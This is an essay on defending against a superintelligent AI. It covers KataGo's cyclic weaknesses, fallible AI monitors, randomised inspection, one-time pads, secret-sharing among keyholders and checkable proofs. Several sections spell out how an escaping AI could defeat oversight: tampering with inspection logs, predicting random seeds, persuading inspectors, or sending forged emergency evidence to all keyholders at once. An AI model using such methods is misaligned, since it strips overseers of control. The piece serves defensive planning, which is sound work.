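KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, David Wu says in an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. But he considers the underlying problem "still unsolved", because there can always be some unusual combination that the added training examples didn't cover. Human players, he says, usually grasp the idea after a few examples. Nobody seems to have published a test of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks against attackers trained specifically to beat them.

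A different network architecture may help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers. They had the original cyclic attacker play games from 24 positions that already contained a ring. It won 70% of games against an ordinary network and 24% against the mixed one. These were small research networks trained on human games. The attacker had also never practised against them, and in the earlier experiments, repaired versions of KataGo did well against old attackers but then lost to new ones.

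KataGo's training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. In its updates, the project describes these networks as stronger and more efficient but reports no tests against new cyclic attacks. The switch may not have fixed the problem, because the 2024 vision transformer was also vulnerable to cyclic attacks, though it was a weaker program with a different design.

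KataGo lost a match in July 2026 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reports in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) that Shin won 2–1, taking the deciding game with a two-stone handicap and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. This handicap win is not evidence about the cyclic weakness.

### Unlimited practice on a frozen copy

Very high average skill can coexist with gaps that a much weaker opponent can exploit, which is encouraging for people preparing against a more capable AI. Such gaps should have been hard to find in Go, because KataGo trained entirely on a game in which an opponent is always trying to beat it, and an attacker can only place stones or pass. A superintelligence may therefore have exploitable weaknesses too, even if it is far better than us on average.

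But a weakness is useful only to someone who finds it in time. Wang and colleagues trained their cyclic attacker for the equivalent of about six years on a single graphics processor. During training, it could play as many games as it liked and lose nearly all of them at first without consequence. KataGo never learned from the games or refused to play. The researchers could also run KataGo's network on any position they chose, and every game ended with a clear result they could use to judge whether the attack was improving.

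The May 2023 results show the effect of these conditions. The old attacker won no games against the repaired KataGo until it had also practised against that version. Practice against a similar program can partly substitute for practice against the target. Without retraining, the attacker won 6% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and humans who understood the idea behind the attack did far better.

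An escaped AI would probably not give people the same opportunity. It might change its methods after each attempt, or prevent a second attempt. Tseng and colleagues suggest defending Go programs by updating them while an attacker is still learning. A general AI might also be able to read an explanation of its mistake and stop making it, which human Go players can do but KataGo can't.

The AI's makers are in a better position before they release it, because they have a copy that they can keep fixed and run in as many simulated situations as their computing power allows. The most practical use of the Go result seems to be to search for weaknesses early, by machine, and keep some of them in reserve. This would be harder than in Go because a simulated laboratory may differ from the real one in ways that matter, the AI may behave differently if it recognises a test, and a weakness found in one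 version may be gone from the next.

### The same gaps in the defenders' own AI

Defenders who use AI systems to monitor other AI systems have to expect the monitors to have vulnerabilities too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) focuses on this problem. It was published by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that employed several members of both Go teams. Many plans for making an advanced AI safe rely on helper systems that score its behaviour, check its answers or inspect its workings, and those plans fail if the AI can fool the helpers. In 2023 FAR.AI subjectively guessed that there was a 20% chance that researchers would solve this kind of vulnerability before AI transforms the world, and a 35% chance that they would never solve it.

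The amount of practice an AI gets at fooling a helper also matters, and developers sometimes provide that practice by using the helper's scores in training. Training then rewards whatever gets a high score, even when the helper gives that score by mistake. This puts the AI in a similar position to the Go attacker, with a very large number of attempts and a clear signal after each. FAR.AI considers a helper much harder to fool if developers use it only for a final check, because the AI may know little about it and can't learn by trial and error. But FAR.AI warns against relying on secrecy, since people have often fooled AI systems they couldn't study, and a superintelligence might be more inventive. The attacks that also worked against other Go programs support this warning.

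Both lessons are sound, but the discouraging one should probably count for more in planning. Defenders can use a gap in the AI only if they find it before it closes and it works in the situation they face, while any gap of their own that the AI might find puts them in trouble. An alarm that relies on an AI monitor therefore needs a backup that doesn't depend on the monitor's judgement. The ban on early passing was a small defence of that kind. The next attacker beat KataGo by another route, but it won no games with the passing trick, because KataGo no longer relied on its network to judge when passing was safe.

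## Strategies with a guaranteed result: solved games and random inspection

KataGo was superhuman at Go, but nobody had proved that it couldn't be beaten, and weaker opponents beat it. For some games, mathematicians can prove that a particular strategy gets at least a certain result against every possible opponent. This guarantee holds however capable the opponent is, even if it is a superintelligence.

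The basic result is the minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1928. It covers games with two players and finitely many strategies in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Game theorists call these games zero-sum. Players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing between moves at random with fixed probabilities. If x is the first player's mixed strategy, y is the second player's, and E(x, y) is the first player's average gain, then

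max over x of (min over y of E(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of E(x, y)) = v

On the left, the first player reveals x and the opponent picks the best reply. On the right, the opponent reveals y first. The two sides are equal, even though choosing second, with that knowledge, can never hurt and might be expected to help. Game theorists call this shared value, v, the value of the game. The first player therefore has a strategy that averages at least v against any opponent, even one who knows all the strategy's probabilities in advance.

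### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The first player wins a penny if the choices match and loses a penny if they differ. Someone who chooses by instinct tends to fall into patterns, and a superintelligence would presumably be very good at finding them. If it could predict every choice, it would win every round.

A fair coin gives the opponent nothing to predict. If the opponent plays heads with probability q, the chance of a match is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ whatever q is, so the first player breaks even on average. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, the opponent could win an average of a fifth of a penny per round by always playing tails. Krueger writes in *Matching Pennies and Strategy* that the mixed strategy protects a rational player from exploitation.

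Tossing a coin doesn't protect a player from losing any particular round. The superintelligence still wins half the rounds on average, and if a single loss were fatal, the coin-tosser's chance of surviving ten rounds would be 1 in 1,024. Tossing a coin also only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays heads, because the strategy that can't be exploited in this game also can't take advantage of an opponent's mistakes.

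### Checkers and poker

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues present a strategy for checkers that gets at least a draw against any opponent, with either colour. Starting from positions with a single piece, they calculated the result with perfect play for every position with up to ten pieces, about 39 trillion in all. They also searched forward from the opening until the lines they needed reached positions they had already solved. They needed only one good move at each turn for the side following the strategy, but had to cover every reply. This let them solve a game of 5 × 10²⁰ positions with a forward search of only around 10¹⁴.

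Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest checkers player who ever lived, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. A beginner who looked up every move in the solution would never lose, even to a superintelligence. The beginner doesn't need to understand the moves, because computers worked them out beforehand, on and off over 18 years, with no opponent trying to interfere.

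The beginner has to follow the solution from the start. One of the openings that Schaeffer and colleagues solved is a forced loss for Black after three moves, so a beginner who has already played them as Black will lose to perfect play even with the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess, with perhaps 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ positions, to remain unsolved for a long time.

Checkers players can see the whole board, but titotal expected secret information to favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. Poker tests that better because it has hidden cards and bluffing. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a nearly perfect strategy, first announced in 2015, for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. A program called Cepheus repeatedly played against itself and shifted towards the actions that would have worked better. After it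 had run for 68.5 days on 200 computers, even the best possible opponent could win no more than about a thousandth of a big blind (the basic unit of stakes) per hand on average. Cleverer bluffing can't raise that limit, because the calculation covers every way of bluffing.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because someone who used the best possible counter-strategy for 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, for 70 years would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of ending up behind. This standard suits human opponents, but an AI could play much faster. After a billion hands, it would be about a million big blinds ahead on average and almost certain to have made a profit, though no amount of intelligence would increase its tiny average gain per hand.

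Earlier poker programs had the same kind of hidden weakness as KataGo. Hyperborean 2009 lost to Cepheus by only 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand, slightly less than its 2008 predecessor did. But a perfect exploiter could have won 441 thousandths per hand playing against the 2009 program, compared with 267 against the 2008 version.

### Checking a random sample

Random inspection uses the same idea to help overseers check an AI that they can't outthink. Suppose they check each of its actions with probability p, independently of the others, and a harmful project needs k forbidden actions. The chance that none of the k gets checked is (1 − p)^k, so

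chance of at least one check = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the formula behind Carlsmith's example of overseers who check one action in a thousand, which is the first row of this table:

| Share of actions checked | 5 forbidden actions | 100 forbidden actions | 1,000 forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

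When p, the share of actions inspected, is small, the chance of checking at least one of a harmful project's k forbidden actions depends almost entirely on the product of p and k. Doubling the number of forbidden actions the project needs therefore raises that chance about as much as doubling the number of inspections, and may require far fewer resources. To have a 95% chance of checking at least one of five forbidden actions, overseers would have to inspect about 45% of everything the AI does. If the project needed 3,000 forbidden actions, inspecting one action in a thousand would be enough.

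The AI's intelligence doesn't appear in the formula, but it can affect k. A more capable AI may do in five steps what its overseers thought would take a thousand. The minimum number of steps therefore has to come from a limit that better planning can't get around, not from a belief that such projects usually take many steps. For example, if the AI has to send out a one-terabyte file to escape and the network allows at most one gigabyte per transfer, it needs about a thousand transfers, unless it can compress the file or find another way out.

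Inspection can also make an attempt less attractive. In the earlier example, the AI preferred cooperation unless its chance of success was above 60%. If inspecting a single forbidden action is enough to stop the attempt, randomly inspecting one action in a thousand brings that chance below 60% when the attempt requires at least 511 forbidden actions.

Checking everything at the same rate wastes effort when some actions would do more harm than others. Imagine one guard and two rooms, where a theft causes a loss of 3 from room A and 1 from room B, and the guard always stops a theft in the room being guarded. If the guard always watches A, the thief robs B and the loss is 1. If the guard picks a room by flipping a fair coin, the thief robs A and the average loss is 1.5. The best plan is to watch A three-quarters of the time, at random, which makes the average loss 0.75 whichever room the thief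 chooses. Knowing the whole plan doesn't help the thief, as long as the guard's choice for that night stays secret.

### Randomised checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Airport police in Los Angeles have used a more complicated version of this calculation. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that the police began using in August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and a few months later to assign dog patrols to the eight terminals. Before ARMOR, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), the police set up one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating sequence, so a patient observer could have worked out where the next one would be.

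ARMOR's designers assume that attackers have watched long enough to know the probability of each schedule, but don't know which one the program drew that day. The program finds the probabilities that give the police the best average result when each type of attacker responds in its own best interest. The game isn't zero-sum, since an attacker might value the publicity even after being caught, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply directly. But the police still plan against an opponent who knows their strategy, so television reports about ARMOR shouldn't make it less effective.

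Much of the evidence for ARMOR comes from calculations within its own model. On a typical Friday in that model, three dog teams with weighted schedules gave the police an average score of 1.37, while six teams spread evenly at random gave −1.47. Taylor and colleagues also report laboratory games in which people played the attacker for money. These games tested the schedules against real people, who don't always choose the best reply that the model predicts. ARMOR's schedules did better than evenly random ones under every condition, including when the attackers couldn't observe the defence.

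Results from the airport are harder to interpret. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, and Pita, Bellamane and colleagues write in *Security Applications* that police reported more arrests for drug offences and concealed weapons after the program started. But the security budget had also grown, so the airport could run several checkpoints at a time instead of one. Nobody knows how many weapons got through, or how many attackers stayed away. Taylor and colleagues call the firearms data encouraging but not conclusive, which seems right, because the data don't show how many of the finds were due to the randomisation.

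### How an inspection guarantee fails

A check catches a forbidden action only if the checker recognises it. If checkers recognise a fraction r of the forbidden actions they check, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − pr)^k. With p = 0.001, k = 1,000 and r = 10%, that is about 10% instead of 63%. Even this assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent. An AI that found one kind of action they always misjudge could use it a thousand times, as the Go attackers did with their rings of stones. It might also choose steps that look harmless individually, so that only someone who saw many of them together would notice the plan.

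Carlsmith considers this more fundamental than the problem of too few or slow inspections, which developers can reduce by using more computing power for automated checks. Random inspection is therefore most valuable for actions that a simple rule can classify, such as transfers that must go to an approved address.

The random choices must also be unpredictable. Programs often produce "random" numbers by a fixed method from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who learns the method and the seed can reproduce the list. An AI with the list would take its forbidden actions when nobody was going to check. Overseers can make the sample harder to predict by using a physical source of randomness, as they might for encryption keys, and by drawing the sample only after the AI has committed to its actions. They shouldn't pick the sample themselves, because people are bad at behaving randomly.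 The Los Angeles police can override ARMOR's schedules for reasons such as a specific tip-off, and overseers might want to do the same. But Pita, Jain and colleagues warn that frequent overrides would destroy the guarantee, so the program alerts users who force an unlikely choice or forbid a likely one.

A check may also come too late. If the AI can complete d more forbidden actions before anyone responds, only a check on roughly the first k − d actions is early enough, so the chance of catching the AI in time is about 1 − (1 − p)^(k − d). If the AI needs 1,000 actions and can finish 900 of them during the delay, that chance is only about 10%. An alarm that stops the AI automatically or a limit on how fast it can act would make d smaller. Overseers could also hold each action back until the time for checking it has passed, which removes the problem for any action that can wait.

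The guarantee also doesn't cover moves that the model leaves out. Attackers in ARMOR's checkpoint model can only choose one of the listed roads or stay at home, so the guarantee doesn't apply to someone who arrives on foot. A checkers player with a perfect table could still lose to an opponent who secretly changes the table. An AI under random inspection might alter the log from which overseers draw their sample, or persuade an inspector to approve what it did. Actions missing from the log have no chance of being checked, however high p is for the logged ones.

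Even within its rules, a game may be hard to describe correctly, and the theorem applies to the game as described, even if the description is wrong. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues note that a similar program for assigning air marshals to flights may need hundreds of thousands of numbers, many of which must come from experts' judgement. Taylor and colleagues found that multiplying the police's losses from successful attacks by four hardly changed ARMOR's schedules, but they acknowledge that other errors could change them a great deal.

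Finally, the guaranteed result may be bad. In the form of poker that Bowling and colleagues solved, the dealer has an advantage of nearly 0.09 big blinds per hand, so a perfect player who never dealt would lose over time to another perfect player. In one calculation for Los Angeles airport, weighted randomisation with a single checkpoint raised the police's average score from −2.11 to −1.72, still an expected loss. With three checkpoints, their score was positive for every mix of attackers that Pita, Jain and colleagues tried.

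## Encryption and shared keys against an unlimited codebreaker

Overseers can choose inspections at random so that an AI can't predict them, and encryption uses randomness to protect secrets. The sender scrambles a message with a key, usually a long string of random digits, and the receiver needs a key to unscramble it. With related methods, a computer can check that an order came from someone entitled to give it. An AI that could defeat all these methods could read its makers' plans and forge their orders.

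*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (Vermeer and Heitzenrater, 2025), a paper from RAND, a US research organisation, considers whether such methods could hold against a superintelligence. It hypothesises that reliable safeguards are feasible, because even a superintelligence would face limits on computation, information and physical action. It doesn't claim that a perfect defence is possible.

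### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe safeguards using four terms from security engineering: primitives, protocols, practices and the threat model. A primitive is a building block that rests on mathematics or physics, such as a cipher. A protocol is a set of rules for using primitives, for example that Alice and Bob never use a key twice. Practices are the arrangements that keep a protocol usable, such as where Alice and Bob store their keys. These distinctions help in judging an attack, since a burglar who steals a key from a drawer has defeated a practice but not the cipher.

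In their example, Alice wants to send Bob a message, and an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. AIvan becomes more powerful in steps, and Alice and Bob keep adding layers of protection:

1. AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline.
2. AIvan might pick up radio signals from their equipment, so they put it inside a metal cage, called a Faraday cage.
3. AIvan might have a quantum computer, which could break much of the encryption now in use, so they switch to post-quantum algorithms designed to resist one.
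4. AIvan might find new mathematics that defeats those algorithms, or even discover new physics, so they finally use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that each layer makes AIvan use more time, computing power or energy, and that the layers make its attempts easier to detect. That seems true of the first three. The one-time pad gives stronger protection, because no amount of computing power will recover the message from what Alice sends. New physics could still help AIvan in other ways, perhaps by letting it see through the cage or predict the output of the device that generated the key.

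### Why nobody can break a one-time pad

Suppose Alice and Bob number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. Alice adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 if the total is above 25. This is how she sends STAY with the random key QXCM:

| | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | S (18) | T (19) | A (0) | Y (24) |
| Key | Q (16) | X (23) | C (2) | M (12) |
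| Text sent | I (8) | Q (16) | C (2) | K (10) |

Bob subtracts the key and recovers STAY. AIvan sees only IQCK. It can try all 456,976 four-letter keys. QXCM will give it STAY, but WCHG will give it MOVE, and every other four-letter message also has exactly one key that produces it. Alice was equally likely to draw any of these keys, so AIvan cannot tell which message she meant.

The same reasoning works for a message of any length n. Let P(m) be the probability that AIvan gave to message m before it intercepted anything. Whatever m is, exactly one of the 26ⁿ keys turns it into the intercepted text c, so the chance of seeing c is 1/26ⁿ for every message. By Bayes' rule,

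P(m given c) = P(m) × (1/26ⁿ) / (1/26ⁿ) = P(m)

If AIvan gave MOVE a 10% chance before seeing the intercepted text, it should still do so afterwards. The mathematician Claude Shannon published this result in 1949. Cryptographers call this protection information-theoretic security, because the intercepted text doesn't contain the information AIvan needs. The guarantee doesn't depend on AIvan's capabilities, and its proof is short enough for anyone to check.

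The proof assumes that the key is truly random and secret, and that Alice never uses it again. If she encrypts two messages with the same key, AIvan can subtract one intercepted text from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the messages. A correct guess at part of one message then reveals the corresponding part of the other. During the Second World War, Soviet pad makers printed some key pages twice. American codebreakers exploited the reuse to read all or part of about 3,000 messages.

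A one-time pad also doesn't stop AIvan from changing a message. If AIvan guesses that IQCK means STAY, it can replace it with CLXQ, which Bob will read as MOVE. To prevent this, Alice shares two more secret random numbers with Bob in advance, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, where p is a large prime. She turns her message into a number m below p and sends the message along with the remainder when am + b is divided by p, which Bob checks. Even after AIvan sees this remainder, all p remainders are equally likely for any other message, so a forgery has a 1 in p chance of passing Bob's check. With p = 2¹²⁷ − 1, that chance is less than 1 in 10³⁸, however intelligent AIvan is. Alice and Bob need new numbers for the next message.

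Few people use one-time pads, because the sender and receiver must first exchange a key as long as all the messages they will ever send. A one-terabyte drive full of random data would cover 500 million messages of 2,000 characters. Exchanging drives would be manageable for short orders between people who can meet in person, but not for the traffic of every website.

### Splitting a secret between several people

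If one person holds the key, AIvan only has to rob or persuade that person. Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore suggest secret-sharing schemes and rules that require several people's approval. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into n shares so that any t shares can recover it, but t − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

The simplest version needs two shares and uses a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is the height at another point. Two points determine a line, but one doesn't. Shamir's method keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number. With the prime 11, the secret 7 and a randomly chosen slope of 4, the share for keyholder x is

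share = remainder of (7 + 4x) ÷ 11

The shares for keyholders 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 0, 4 and 8. Keyholders 1 and 2 can subtract their shares to get the slope, 4 − 0 = 4, and then calculate the secret as 0 − 4 = −4, to which they add 11 to get 7. Keyholder 1 alone knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 11. Each secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so an AI that steals this share is no closer to the secret, just as it was no closer to Alice's message. To require t shares, Shamir replaces the line with a curve that has t − 1 random coefficients.

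The keyholders lose this protection when they combine their shares, because the computer that does so then holds the whole secret. They can also lock themselves out if the secret requires all five shares and one is forgotten.

### Ciphers that are only hard to break

Most everyday encryption has computational security, which means that an attacker could break it in principle but would need far too long. The widely used cipher AES-256 has a key of 256 bits, so there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, possible keys. Trying them all would run into a physical limit that Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. If a computer could test a key by erasing only one bit, trying every key would take

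2²⁵⁶ × kT ln 2 ≈ (1.2 × 10⁷⁷) × (2.9 × 10⁻²³ J) ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁴ J

Turning the Sun's entire mass into energy would supply less than a ten-millionth of that. Computers that never erase information could in theory avoid Landauer's limit, but nobody has built one that could do such a search.

Trying every key is only one method, and an attacker might have a better one. In a puzzle cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. Trying them all at a billion a second would take around 13 billion years, but puzzle solvers break the cipher in minutes by looking for the most common letters.

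AES has no known weakness of that sort, but a quantum method that Lov Grover published in 1996 would find a 256-bit key in about 2¹²⁸ steps. If each step erases one bit, the minimum energy falls to about 10¹⁶ joules, less than the world's power stations generate in an hour. A real attack would use vastly more energy, and it would take about 10²² years at a billion steps a second because the steps have to follow one another. AES-256 therefore still looks safe. But Grover's idea alone lowered the apparent physical minimum by a factor of more than 10³⁸, so a calculation about brute force can't show what a superintelligence would need.

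Nobody has proved, for any practical cipher with a short, reusable key, that there is no fast way to break it. For ciphers of this kind, such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports rumours in late November that AI models were close to settling that question. People trust ciphers because experts have tried for years to break them and failed. This is good evidence about what human experts can do, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would be better at breaking ciphers.

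The risk seems greatest for public-key encryption, which lets strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. It relies on problems with a lot of mathematical structure, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, and shortcuts work by exploiting such structure. A large enough quantum computer would find those factors quickly, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published post-quantum standards based on other problems.

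### Hardness assumptions that AI overturned in 2026

In October 2026, a model from the AI company OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used to argue that many other problems are hard. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis concerns logical formulas with n true-or-false variables. Trying every combination to see whether one makes the formula true takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that the worst cases always take exponential time. The new algorithm is faster for large enough formulas. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2²⁶⁶).

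On 30 November, another AI company, Anthropic, published results that came closer to systems in use. NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For efficiency, the standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic's models found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. As the structured parts get larger, the computation it needs grows far more slowly than in earlier attacks. Ryan (2026) points out in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the advantage appears only at extremely large sizes, whereas the standards use fixed sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024.

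CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest standard versions. Older attacks need far fewer, but even those are far beyond anyone's reach. The cryptographers expect improvements to the new attack soon, though they don't know whether these will make the standards any easier to break. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, which the cryptographers count as meaningful evidence that those lattices are secure. That evidence applies only to codebreakers about as good as the models that tried.

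The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced a few days later, on 5 December, do affect the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at both companies had separately found them while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies write that the weaknesses "have always existed". They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent.

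The companies haven't named the affected systems and are keeping their methods secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several unapproved kinds of encryption. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, these include some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but the NSA doesn't identify any of them as broken in its guidance. Outsiders therefore can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. But two companies found them independently within months, so others can probably find them too.

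Computational security is likely to fail against a more capable adversary in roughly this way. People relied on a false assumption and found out only when better codebreakers arrived, who this time worked for the defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace the affected cryptography in their systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. A presidential order in June 2026 had given US agencies until 2035 to complete the same change.

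An AI can also record encrypted messages now and wait until it can read them. The NSA warns that adversaries are already doing this. A cipher must therefore withstand the most capable codebreaker that will exist while the secret still matters. This is a strong reason to use a one-time pad for the few secrets that must last for decades. For everything else, CIRG recommends combining ciphers that rest on different kinds of mathematics and building systems that let engineers replace a cipher quickly. Combining ciphers helps less if one discovery breaks several at once.

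### Hard problems don't make an AI weak

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* rejects nearly every step of a much broader argument about hard problems. The argument is that most tasks become enormously harder as they get bigger, so even a very intelligent AI could handle only slightly bigger ones than humans can, and would gain little by it. The theorems behind it mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, and an agent can often manage with a good answer in a typical case. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is a standard hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the best possible length. An AI can also use more hardware or change the problem, and a small advantage may be enough to win a competition. Chess and Go are hard in the same formal sense, and computers still play both better than any human.

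Gwern's objections hold for most of what an AI would want to do. Codebreaking is unusual because approximate answers are useless. A key with one wrong digit normally produces gibberish. Users also choose their keys at random, so an attacker can't count on getting an easy case. But two of the objections still apply in full. A hardness assumption may be false, as several turned out to be in 2026, and an attacker may find a way to avoid the problem altogether.

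One participant in the discussion of *10 quick takes about AGI* expects some ciphers to hold even against a superintelligence, but doubts that this will matter. An AI that could take apart both the owner of a bitcoin key and the owner's computer, atom by atom, would have little reason to crack the key. This is a good argument against relying on encryption alone to protect people. It is less convincing for the period before an AI can do such things, when a secret it can't read or an order it can't forge might help keep it from gaining that ability.

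### Stealing keys and persuading their holders

Spies seldom need to break a cipher. Gwern lists NSA methods that the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed. The agency intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapped private cables, obtained keys by legal order or burglary, and put hidden weaknesses into security software. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of the underlying mathematics is often among the least important factors in a system's security.

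*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, makes a similar criticism. It objects especially to RAND's suggestion that many existing safeguards "might be sufficient" against an arbitrarily intelligent AI, since human attackers have already got past many of them. They got past cryptography by manipulating people. This criticism seems right about whole systems as people run them. It doesn't affect the proof for the one-time pad, but Alice still has to store the pad, and an attacker could manipulate someone who has access to it.

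Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that an AI can't be sure of persuading anyone, and that it risks exposure whenever it tries. Defenders can add to its difficulties by requiring several people to act together. In the story of Alice and Bob, the RAND report concludes that this can reduce AIvan's chance of success to a "vanishingly small" one. If AIvan needs n keyholders, and persuades each of them independently with probability q, its chance of persuading them all is qⁿ:

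| Chance of persuading one keyholder (q) | 3 keyholders | 5 keyholders | 10 keyholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Five keyholders are an excellent defence against an AI that can persuade one person in ten. If the AI can persuade nine in ten, it would take 44 keyholders to bring its chance of persuading them all below 1%. Nobody knows what fraction of people a superintelligence could persuade. In role-plays of an AI talking its way out of confinement, the humans playing the AI have persuaded some guards and failed with others.

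Spare keyholders make the AI's task easier. Suppose q, the AI's independent chance of obtaining each share, is 50%. If there are three shares and all are needed to recover the secret, the AI succeeds 12.5% of the time. If any three of five are enough, so that the secret can still be recovered after two people lose their shares, the AI succeeds 50% of the time.

A bigger problem is that the keyholders' decisions may not be independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AIvan has an approach that works on all of them, such as a forged order from a boss they share. Otherwise it persuades each one separately with probability 10%. Its chance against n keyholders is then

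0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ

This chance is 14.5% with one keyholder. With five, it would fall to about 0.006% if their decisions were independent, but because they are not, it stays just above 5%. Adding a hundred more keyholders would not bring it below 5%.

Deception probably creates more of this correlation than ordinary persuasion does. An AI that argues for its own release has to persuade people with different temperaments. But if it sends all five keyholders the same convincing but false evidence of an emergency, each may reasonably approve the request, and none will have a reason to raise the alarm. Extra keyholders help only if they have different ways of checking the evidence.

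Ideally, the keyholders would therefore work for different organisations and not rely on the same advisers or computer systems. They could meet in person to check a request, which would make forged messages less useful. They could also agree in advance on the few situations in which they would release the secret, so that a clever argument for an exception would be a warning sign. An AI might still create a real emergency that met their conditions.

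## Proofs and verified software that a weaker party can check

Readers can check every step of a mathematical proof without trusting its author, whereas keyholders who receive an urgent request from an AI have to decide whether to believe it. Proofs help the weaker side because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it.

In July 2026, the AI model Claude Fable helped to show that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Such a map is reversible close to a given point if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity from calculus, is not zero there. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map that meets this condition everywhere is reversible as a whole. The counterexample, a map F of three variables, has a determinant of −2 everywhere but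 can't be reversed, because it sends three different points, (0, 0, −0.25), (1, −1.5, 6.5) and (−1, 1.5, 6.5), to the same point, (−0.25, 0, 0).

This map can't be reversed, because it sends all three points to the same output. Confirming that they share an output takes a few minutes of arithmetic. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls the whole verification extremely quick, but thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. About 1,300 unwanted terms in the determinant have to vanish, and each of the map's three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A computer-checked version, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), is dated one day after the announcement.

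A counterexample is especially easy to check. But defenders usually want to know that something will never happen, whatever the adversary tries, which requires an argument that covers every case.

### Accepting a proof from an author nobody trusts

A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise language. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, such as deriving "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A proof checker is a program that checks each step. Checking the steps doesn't require understanding the idea behind the proof, so the checker can be far simpler than whatever found the proof. If the axioms and the checker are sound, even a superintelligence can't get the checker to accept a proof of a false statement.

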